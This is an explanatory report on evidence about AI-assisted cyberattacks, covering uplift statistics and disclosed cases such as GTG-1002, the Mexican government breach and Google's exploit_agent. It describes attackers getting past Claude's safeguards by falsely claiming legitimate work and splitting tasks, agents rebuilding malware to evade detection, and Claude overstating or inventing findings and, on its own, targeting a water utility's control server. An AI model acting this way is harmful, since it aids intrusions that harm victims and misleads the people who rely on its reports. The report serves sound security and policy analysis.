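# Evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm misuse, and damage done by groups of AI agents

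## How AI misuse is documented and measured

AI misuse is the use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm, such as by breaking into computers or getting help with building a weapon. Researchers often study it together with harm that no user intended, such as when a chatbot's replies push a person in crisis towards self-harm, or when AI systems working with little supervision damage computers that nobody told them to touch. Nearly all the systems involved are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text and computer code to produce both. The evidence comes from AI companies, security firms, courts, government institutes and academic experiments, and varies widely in quality. Some of it describes real attackers but cannot show how common they are, and some measures effects fairly precisely but only in volunteers with no intention of attacking anyone.

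### Agents and the controls on them

A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. An AI agent keeps going. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe it as a language model in a loop: it plans how to make progress on a task, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. The tools might be a command line, a web browser or a company's database. The software around the model, which runs the loop and supplies tools, memory and instructions, is the scaffold. (Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop a "harness"; Anthropic's security staff, among others, use one word for all of it.)

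An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, already delegated work this way in 2025. An agent swarm is a larger group whose members share information or divide work, whether or not anyone arranged it. Agents can form a swarm just by using the same message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that learned attack techniques from one another's posts.

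Developers try at several points to limit what people and agents can do with a model. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. A safety classifier is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones, so it can still work when the model would have complied. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Anthropic's classifiers block individual requests for things like ransomware, while a verification programme lets security professionals carry on with work that attackers also do.

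According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, staff close accounts after they detect suspicious activity, investigate it and, if they can, work out who is behind it. The banned person keeps whatever the model has already produced. A developer also cannot ban anyone from an open-weight model, because people can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. It restricts which systems an AI agent can affect, whatever the model attempts. But an agent that has to install software or look something up needs some outside access, and any such access is a possible way to escape the sandbox.

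### The stages of an intrusion

Most computer break-ins go through similar stages, and much of the evidence on AI-assisted hacking concerns which stages the AI handles. The usual reference for these stages is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists fourteen stages from it. In April 2026 MITRE split one of them, "defense evasion", in two (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), so counts from before and after that date are not fully comparable.

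An attacker first finds targets by gathering facts about an organisation's staff and systems, and sets up the accounts and servers the attack will need. The attacker then usually gets in by tricking someone into giving up a password or by using a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software. An exploit is the code or steps that use the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

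The first computer an attacker breaks into rarely holds anything valuable. So the attacker explores the network, steals more passwords, gains higher permissions and moves from one computer to the next, while hiding from security software and leaving a way back in. The attacker then steals data. Criminals profit by selling it, demanding money not to publish it, or locking the victim's files and charging for the key, while a spy agency may want only the information.

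An attack succeeds only if every one of these stages succeeds, so a study that finds a large benefit on one stage has not shown an equally large benefit for the whole attack. For example, someone with an independent 80% chance of success at each of five stages would complete the attack about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Perfect help with one stage would raise that only to about 41% (0.8⁴).

### Uplift, and three ways to state it

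Uplift is how much better, faster or more widely a person can do something with AI than with the best alternative, usually the internet alone. A chatbot that provides dangerous instructions gives little uplift if a search engine finds the same instructions in a minute. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that many safety tests stop once a model has produced harmful text, so they don't measure what a determined person could have done without the model.

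Not everyone uses the word this way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at the think tank RAND apply it to any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful real-world tasks, and OpenAI has used it for a model's improvement over an earlier one.

Even with an agreed definition, the same result can sound small or alarming. In an invented trial, for example, 200 volunteers attempt a security exercise. Half are randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. Of the 100 volunteers with AI, 60 finish the exercise, compared with 40 of the 100 without it.

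| Measure | Calculation | Result | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 60% − 40% | 20 points | 6 to 34 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 60% ÷ 40% | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Odds ratio | (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) | 2.25 | 1.3 to 4.0 |

Odds are successes divided by failures, so the AI group's 60% success rate gives odds of 1.5, and the other group's 40% gives odds of about 0.67. A journalist could truthfully write that AI added 20 percentage points to the success rate, made success 50% more likely, or raised the odds by 125%. Readers are misled if they take the odds ratio for a ratio of success rates. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, warn that the odds ratio always makes the effect look larger, and increasingly so as the outcome becomes more common. In a real trial of subsidised malaria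 tests, which *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* uses as its example, 73.8% of one group got tested against 51% of the other, which gives a ratio of 1.45 and an odds ratio of 2.7.

Ratios of success rates also mislead because they hide the starting level. *What's the Risk* gives the example of one risk that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% and another that doubles from 45% to 90%. Both have a ratio of 2. In misuse research the starting level is often close to zero, because few untrained people can complete a serious attack unaided. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has given people an entirely new ability. That seems risky in a small study. If the groups are the same size and five people succeed with AI, the ratio is 2.5 when two people in the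 other group succeed, 5 when one does and infinite when none does, and luck alone could decide which of these happens. The percentage-point difference changes little across the three cases, which is a good reason to ask for both measures.

The last column of the table gives 95% intervals, which show how much chance could have contributed. The method used to calculate them would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Even with 100 people in each group, the real benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 percentage points. With ten people in each group and the same percentages (six successes against four), the interval runs from roughly minus 23 points to plus 63, so AI might have made people worse at the task. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many participants.

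*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares weapons-related studies, including two small trials, one with eight participants and one with 30. Some of the studies report significance tests and others report ratios, so readers cannot simply average the results.

A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety, because it means only that chance could have produced the gap. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who claim safety to name in advance the smallest effect that would worry them, then show that the real effect is smaller. They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size, since missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines*, by contrast, makes positive findings harder to claim by setting a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal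 claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. For someone deciding whether to release a model, the full confidence interval is probably more useful than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant".

### What each kind of evidence can show

A threat report is an AI or security company's account of malicious activity it has detected. If the company runs the model that was misused, it can see in its logs exactly what the attacker asked for and what the model produced, which no outsider can see. But threat reports leave out attackers the company failed to detect, and the company chooses which of the detected cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for instance, describes its cases as the company's most notable ones rather than typical misuse.

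Larger datasets do not necessarily show how common misuse is or whether it is increasing. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year, and found that the share rated medium risk or higher on the company's own scale rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. They had selected those accounts because the records were detailed enough to classify, and they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from these accounts without knowing the total number of attackers or users, and a growing count may reflect more crime, more customers or more investigators.

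The publisher's interests matter too. A security firm sells protection against the threats it describes, and an AI company has reasons to show that its monitoring works and perhaps to leave out cases where it failed. One security specialist told Cybersecurity Dive to expect businesses to publish research that advances their interests. Reading several publishers helps, though each covers largely different threats. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,308 reports on cyber threats from two decades and found strong regional and industry biases, with very little overlap between what any two firms covered.

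Forensic reports start from the victim's damaged systems, so they can cover attacks that used any model, including one run on the attacker's own hardware. Investigators are good at establishing what the intruder took and when, but much worse at determining what AI contributed. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that they often have to infer AI use from clues such as inhumanly fast activity, which attackers can fake or hide. Investigators occasionally find direct evidence, as when the security firm Gambit Security gained access to one attacker's private servers and found the instructions written for Claude Code. Most victims publish nothing, and the same essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement.

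Court records can include evidence that companies and families would otherwise keep private, such as complete chat logs and sworn testimony, and the opposing side has good reason to challenge it. But a complaint contains one party's allegations and the quotations it chose, and many lawsuits settle before a court has tested either. A verdict decides legal responsibility but may leave open whether the same harm would have happened without the chatbot, which is what uplift measures.

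Randomised controlled trials assign people by chance to have AI or not, so that researchers can attribute differences in results to the AI. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts about 16 studies of AI's effect on human performance, not all of them about misuse. The median study had 110 participants, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies because of security or commercial concerns. Trials use students and professionals in place of real attackers, who do not volunteer. Each trial also tests only a few of the many routes to harm, and a developer may update the model halfway through.

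Some of these flaws bias the result in a known direction. If people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot, measured uplift shrinks, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that ordinary search engines now expose them to AI even if they avoid chatbots. Tasks that nearly everyone fails also hide differences between groups, which may be why the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had too little statistical power. Trials are also slow. The RAND hacking trial that Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues published in May 2026, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested models from 2025.

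Tests of models acting alone are faster and easier to repeat. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a target system. A cyber range is a simulated network for multi-step attacks. The tester counts every attempt, so the success rate can be calculated. Results still depend on the scaffold, and a low score may mean only that the tester used a poor one. A model can also score well in ways the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Most ranges lack active defenders, so a high score is better evidence of ability than of success against a defended company.

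Incident investigations reconstruct events after an agent has taken an unsanctioned action, meaning one outside the scope its operator set or intended. The operator often has a log of every command, so the sequence of events can be much clearer than after a criminal break-in. Motive is harder to establish. Reid and colleagues caution that when they describe an agent as "planning", they mean that its output would suggest planning in a human, without implying human-like understanding or intent. The operator often conducts the investigation and decides how much of the log to release. To estimate how often such incidents happen, outsiders would need the number of similar runs that ended without trouble.

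## How attackers direct AI through an intrusion

Attackers who use AI differ mainly in how much of the work they hand over before they check on it. At one end of the range described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, a person asks the company's model, Claude, for help with malware or a fake login page, then carries out the attack themselves. Further along, Claude runs commands inside the victim's network while a person makes each targeting decision. At the far end, groups of agents explore, break into and steal from several victims' networks at once, for hours or days, with little supervision.

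Between August 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four operations that fall at different points on this range. The company labels each attacker GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", followed by a number. Anthropic's logs are the main evidence in all four cases, and they cover only what the attackers did with Claude.

### Data extortion in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

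The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that covered preferred methods and which targets to prioritise. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal move through victims' networks during live break-ins, collected passwords, and altered malware to hide it from security software. It also did much of the extortion work. It sorted the stolen files, used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a ransom note. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The stolen material included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and export-controlled defence documents.

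It is hard to tell how independently Claude worked. In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. Three months later, when contrasting this operation with a newer one, the company stressed that people had still directed the earlier one. Both descriptions could be accurate if the criminal set the aims and Claude chose how to pursue them, but someone who read only the August report would probably think people were less involved. Anthropic names no victims and does not say whether anyone paid a ransom. The instruction file and ransom notes it published are simulated examples.

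### GTG-1002, stage by stage

The newer operation was a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. SC Media puts the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, which would mean three to five victims.

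The group built its own scaffold, which divided each attack into small technical jobs, passed them to Claude subagents and kept track of the results. The attackers falsely told Claude the work was legitimate and split it up so that its purpose was hard to see. Most of Claude's tools were open-source programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers.

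| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and entered them into the scaffold |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel and looked for weaknesses | Reviewed the findings before the attack went further |
| Breaking in | Found a vulnerability, wrote and tested an exploit, then used it once a person had approved | Reviewed the findings and approved the exploit |
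| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials, and tested what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen credentials and access to the most sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved what to take out |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack so that others could resume it | Apparently handed access to other teams for longer-term spying |

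Anthropic gives typical times for two of these stages. Finding and using a vulnerability took Claude one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. By these figures, the operator accounted for at most about 14% of the combined time in each stage.

Anthropic estimates that Claude performed 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. In a shorter summary for general readers, Anthropic put the figure at 80 to 90% of "the campaign", which is a broader claim because tactical work excludes choosing the targets and building the scaffold. Anthropic also wrote there that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. The summary originally gave Claude's peak speed as thousands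 of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

A rate of several requests per second is good evidence that software was sending Claude its instructions, since nobody types that fast. It is weaker evidence about who was making the decisions, because one person's approval can trigger hundreds of requests.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company does not give an error rate, so outsiders can't work out how much of the time saved was lost to checking.

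Anthropic says the group stole user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data, and that Claude searched one technology company's databases for proprietary information. It does not say how much the group took from any victim.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

In its summary, Anthropic described the operation as a large-scale attack "without substantial human intervention". But Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had done the hardest part of the operation, which was building the scaffold. A person also reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude began testing them. Anthropic's wording seems too strong for an attack in which people built the scaffold, picked every target and approved each escalation.

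Klein also estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. This is the closest thing to an uplift figure for the case, but it is an investigator's estimate, and Anthropic has not published the reasoning behind it.

Critics objected more strongly to the lack of technical evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their networks. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that defenders could do nothing with the report, and that existing security products already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made much the same complaint. In a news article preserved in the AI Incident Database, the researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing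 guff", but also called AI "a super boost".

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. This presumably helped those organisations protect themselves, but it doesn't let the public check Anthropic's account. MITRE's ATT&CK entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, cites Anthropic's own report for every technique, so it doesn't provide separate confirmation.

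Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques is a weaker objection, because Anthropic says the same thing. Anthropic argues that connecting ordinary tools to a model let a few people attack many targets at once. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for the information needed to test that argument: which tasks AI sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene, and where the model failed.

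The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited similarities to the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security, and operators who kept office hours and took weekends off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that such a group would use a closely monitored American model when it could run a model privately, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. No government had publicly backed the attribution when SC Media examined it.

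### Forensic evidence from Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an outside security firm, recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, including conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that 150 gigabytes were stolen, including voter records, civil registry files, government employees' credentials and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. It describes a single unknown attacker, whereas Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) describes a small group that breached nine agencies.

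Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security firm, to help analyse the break-in at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey. For *AI in the Breach*, Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts that AI had written. It concluded that Claude did most of the technical work. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote and tested the tools, and revised them when they failed. One program was 17,000 lines long. Another, for controlling hacked computers, went from basic to professional-grade within two days. The GPT models had a smaller role, processing the data the attacker collected and writing it up in Spanish.

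The attacker gave Claude its tasks and had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment. But while mapping the utility's office network, Claude identified a server that connected that network to the systems monitoring and controlling the water infrastructure. Claude rated the server as a valuable target, researched ways to break in and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial controls.

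The Dragos analysis provides some of the detail that Easterly wanted about GTG-1002. Outsiders could read the scripts, see which ones failed and follow how Claude changed them. The analysis also supports Beaumont, because the scripts relied on publicly known techniques and familiar weaknesses. Dragos says it has not seen fully autonomous attacks on industrial systems. Its analysts judge that AI cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours, which is plausible given the dates on the files, though they had no similar attack without AI to compare it with. Cybersecurity Dive, citing Gambit, reports that the attackers compromised several of the victim organisations with manual hacking methods, so not every break-in can be attributed to AI.

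None of the supposed victims had confirmed the account when Claims Journal reported it. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, the state of Jalisco denied being breached, and most of the others did not comment. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's requests, which is hard to reconcile with the work Gambit and Dragos attribute to its models. Anthropic confirmed that it had investigated and banned the accounts, and said Claude had continued to refuse some requests after the campaign began. Gambit had a commercial reason to seek attention, as it announced $61 million in funding on the same day as its findings. But Dragos' separate examination of the files makes this the best-documented case of the five.

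### GTG-20006 and malware that rebuilds itself

Anthropic describes GTG-20006 as a Russian-linked espionage operation aimed mostly at Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The company counted more than 20 organisations in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live attacks, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and drone manufacturers. The count covers targets at any of these stages, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) says the campaign "hit" them all.

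AI handled parts of every stage of the intrusions. It gathered information on targets, set up the servers for phishing (tricking people into giving up their login details), ran commands on victims' computers and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operator directed the intrusions and stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions for the automated work. A few scheduled jobs, such as renewing stolen access and copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran without human involvement.

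The group also had AI agents check whether security products had begun to recognise its malware. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it, then made it ready for use. Detection normally forces spies to spend time and money writing a new tool. Anthropic argues that automation shifts this burden back to defenders, "at least in theory", but gives no figures for how fast the agents rebuilt the malware or how long the new versions went undetected.

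The group's thefts included the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and email from at least eight other organisations. The group also stole from a North African government technology authority, taking more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published in July before Anthropic's report came out, provides outside evidence for part of this. It describes attackers who tampered with Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues to send guests to fake login pages and fake software updates. Anthropic says GTG-20006 used this method. Microsoft attributes the campaign to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft also found malware disguised as a "Cloud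 Sync Service", which closely matches CloudSyncSvc, a program on Anthropic's list of GTG-20006's malware.

Microsoft says less about the AI. It reports that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations, and it suspects that AI may have helped write one program because the code has a consistent style and full comments. It also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its conclusion about AI may rest partly on their conclusions. Still, both Microsoft and Anthropic published indicators of compromise, so the main complaint about GTG-1002 doesn't apply to this later case. The case also weakens Saade's argument about attribution, since a Russian spying operation with good reason to stay hidden also used a monitored American model.

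### GTG-50014 and the ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it unless the companies pay. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several operators it suspects are affiliates. Most of their intrusions began with a stolen password or access key. The operator gave this to Claude with a general aim, such as retrieving customer data, and left the rest to Claude, which worked out how the victim's systems were arranged, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and continued until the task was finished. Anthropic says that the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. People still tricked employees into giving them access, and extorted victims with the stolen data or sold it.

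One affiliate specialised in attacking companies that hold data for other companies. It breached an online software provider and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. In about 34 hours, the same operation copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the Microsoft cloud accounts of more than 40 companies. Anthropic says AI agents performed nearly all of the work.

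The fastest intrusions were against other victims. The attackers stole data in bulk from an enterprise software company within hours of first gaining access. In another case, they used one stolen developer token to gain full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic gives no comparable times for ShinyHunters intrusions without AI.

Elsewhere, the affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also said they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic reports this only as their claim, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. Some affiliates ran later attacks using AI access stolen from their victims.

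Anthropic is the only source for the AI's role in these cases, and it does not name the victims. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes campaigns from mid-2025 to mid-2026 that used methods associated with ShinyHunters, including deceptive phone calls. Such thefts were clearly happening, but outsiders cannot match Microsoft's campaigns to Anthropic's cases without the victims' names.

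### How far the September 2026 report can be generalised

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides GTG-20006 and GTG-50014, its cyber cases include Chinese-speaking operators who automated the search for new software flaws. Anthropic found that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations. However, Anthropic selected these cases, as it did the 832 banned accounts it analysed, so the finding cannot be generalised to all cyberattacks.

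All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and points to their additional safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but the report would also show no such activity if Anthropic had failed to detect it.

Anthropic also concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. It judges uplift by speed, scale and depth but has no comparison group, so the conclusion rests on its investigators' view of what such campaigns would have required a year earlier. GTG-20006 does little to support it, because Midnight Blizzard was highly capable long before it had AI agents. A better example is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them, though judging how much Claude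 helped would require knowing what that person could do before using it.

Anthropic is more careful about autonomy than it was when describing GTG-1002. It notes that people made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to profit from the results. It also treats autonomy and harm as separate questions, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found.

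## Automated exploitation and stolen access to AI

In the GTG-1002 operation, a person approved each exploit before Claude used it. During 2026, some attackers dropped that step and let software go straight from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Running agents unattended for days takes a lot of expensive computing, and some attackers have made other companies pay for it.

### Attacks built from software updates

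Software companies fix vulnerabilities by releasing patches, which are updates that correct the faulty code. A patch protects only the people who install it, and anyone can compare the new code with the old and often find the flaw. A flaw that already has a patch is called an n-day. Attackers were analyzing patches by hand to identify n-days long before they had language models.

An automated system does the same work continuously. It watches for new versions of widely used programs, compares each with the previous version, and has a model judge which changes were security fixes. The model infers the flaw, writes an exploit and tests it, and the system launches the exploit against sites that may not have installed the patch. If an attempt fails, the model can use the error to revise the exploit. People still decide in advance which software to watch and what kind of site to attack.

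According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google says models do well with n-days because the attacker can concentrate on a small amount of material, such as two versions of the code, the release notes and any published research. A search for zero-days has no such starting point.

### exploit_agent

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a working system of this kind called exploit_agent. It was on a staging server, where attackers keep tools and stolen material. Its operator had left the server open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), exploit_agent was connected to several language models, some from AI companies and some running locally. An AI company that closed the operator's account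 would therefore have cut off only some of those models.

The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords, exploring internal networks and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an attacker back into a web server. One script deleted webshells that rival attackers had installed. Judging by the stolen data, the victims were French media, entertainment and education websites, which Google has not named.

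The configuration file contained comments in Russian, including a description of the AI service keys as being for "auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)" and an instruction to enter the keys there and not in the chat. The instruction sounds like a note from an AI coding assistant to its user, though Google has not said so. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* cautions that the comments are not reliable evidence of where the operator came from, and Google has not attributed the operation to any group or state.

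There is good evidence that somebody built this system and set it up to attack without approval, but much less evidence of what it achieved. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that the attacker had used language models to automate exploitation and gain unauthorised access to organisations. But Google has published no count of successful break-ins, and the stolen data could have come from the password-guessing scripts on the same server. The word "pilot" also suggests a trial. Google released an image of the system examining the code of Spectra, a plugin for the website software WordPress, but as Cybersecurity360 points out, the image does not show that the system found a flaw it could use against every site with the plugin.

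### Competing claims to be first

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe AI ran every stage of the attack without human involvement. Vanderlee's own description is narrower. She called it "the first example that we identified" of an attacker using language models to automate finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to get in. Her description does not cover choosing the targets, and the scripts for later stages do not show whether an agent or a person ran them.

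A year earlier, Anthropic had called GTG-1002 the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Both claims to be first can be true, because the systems differed in scope and human oversight. Claude worked on more stages of the GTG-1002 attacks, but people approved the important steps, while exploit_agent covered fewer stages and apparently needed no approval.

A case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is harder to reconcile with Google's claim. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, used an open-source security-testing platform against a target's web applications. The platform's agents looked for flaws and tried to exploit them on live systems without human supervision. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Google still said that month it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against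 real targets. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, although no criminal or spy agency was behind it. So exploit_agent is probably best understood as the first case that Google itself found among attackers.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months of its November report.

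### GTG-10007's search for unknown flaws

exploit_agent relied on software companies to give away their flaws by fixing them. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, used Claude to look for flaws that nobody had fixed. Anthropic believes they were probably based in Changsha and identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company.

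The group focused on intrusion-detection software and on appliances, the dedicated devices that manage or protect a network. Its agents took a product's software apart and looked for likely flaws, using a growing library of earlier findings. They then wrote exploits, tested them on copies of the product in the group's lab, and revised them until one worked. The group added working exploits to a private collection. The agents continued this research while the operators were away.

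One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Anthropic does not say how many were real, but the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one major security product and developed working exploits for several families of appliances. That is a striking output for two undergraduates and their colleagues, though nobody knows what they could have found without Claude.

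It is less clear whether the new exploits did any damage. The group tried to use exploits against the same kinds of appliance at government organisations around the world, but Anthropic does not report whether those attempts succeeded. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, and Anthropic describes break-ins at three: an education-technology company that lost student data, a retailer, and a Southeast Asian government agency that lost citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses. Anthropic does not link any of these break-ins to a zero-day. Some of the group's access came from weak or stolen passwords.

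### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

The GTG-1002 group built its own scaffold, but other attackers can download one. Companies often pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and programmers have published open-source frameworks that automate this work with AI agents. Google tracks five that attackers could use: PentAGI, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike AI and ARTEX. They divide an attack among specialised agents, which choose each step based on the result of the last. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes how CAIRN's agents observe a system, assess what they have learned, decide what to do and do it.

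The evidence of real use varies widely between the five tools. Google saw attackers use CAIRN in intrusion activity against the US aerospace sector. Another attacker used a customised version of PentAGI against organisations in Asia from late August to early October 2026, but Business Standard describes only reconnaissance and scanning for vulnerabilities, which come before a break-in. Google's analysts saw experiments with CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI. The evidence for ARTEX has the strongest outside support, because the FBI issued an alert on 13 November warning that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors.

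These frameworks mostly exploit simple vulnerabilities. They also leave many traces, which Google describes as trading "stealth for velocity". John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed problems, but much faster and at greater scale. Quieter uses of AI may be missing from this evidence.

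Google also sells AI security products. In *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, a short public summary of the November findings, Google argues that people cannot defend against attacks at machine speed, then immediately presents those products. The FBI alert is useful partly because the FBI does not sell such products.

### PaperCut and PHP

Two episodes from the second half of 2026 show what can follow once a flaw becomes public. In the first, in August, attackers combined two flaws in print servers made by PaperCut, an Australian company whose software manages office printing, to run commands without logging in. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that GreyNoise, a security firm that monitors attack traffic across the internet, found a campaign that began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker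 went from initial access to full administrative control of a network within minutes.

GreyNoise thinks the attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to list targets. Information Age states this without the "probably", but GreyNoise's caution seems right. Investigators in the Mexican case had the attacker's conversations with a model, while the evidence for AI here comes from clues in the attack. Four days is also not fast enough to prove AI use by itself. The PaperCut case is therefore good evidence that a newly disclosed flaw can lead to mass break-ins within days, but only moderate evidence that AI was the reason.

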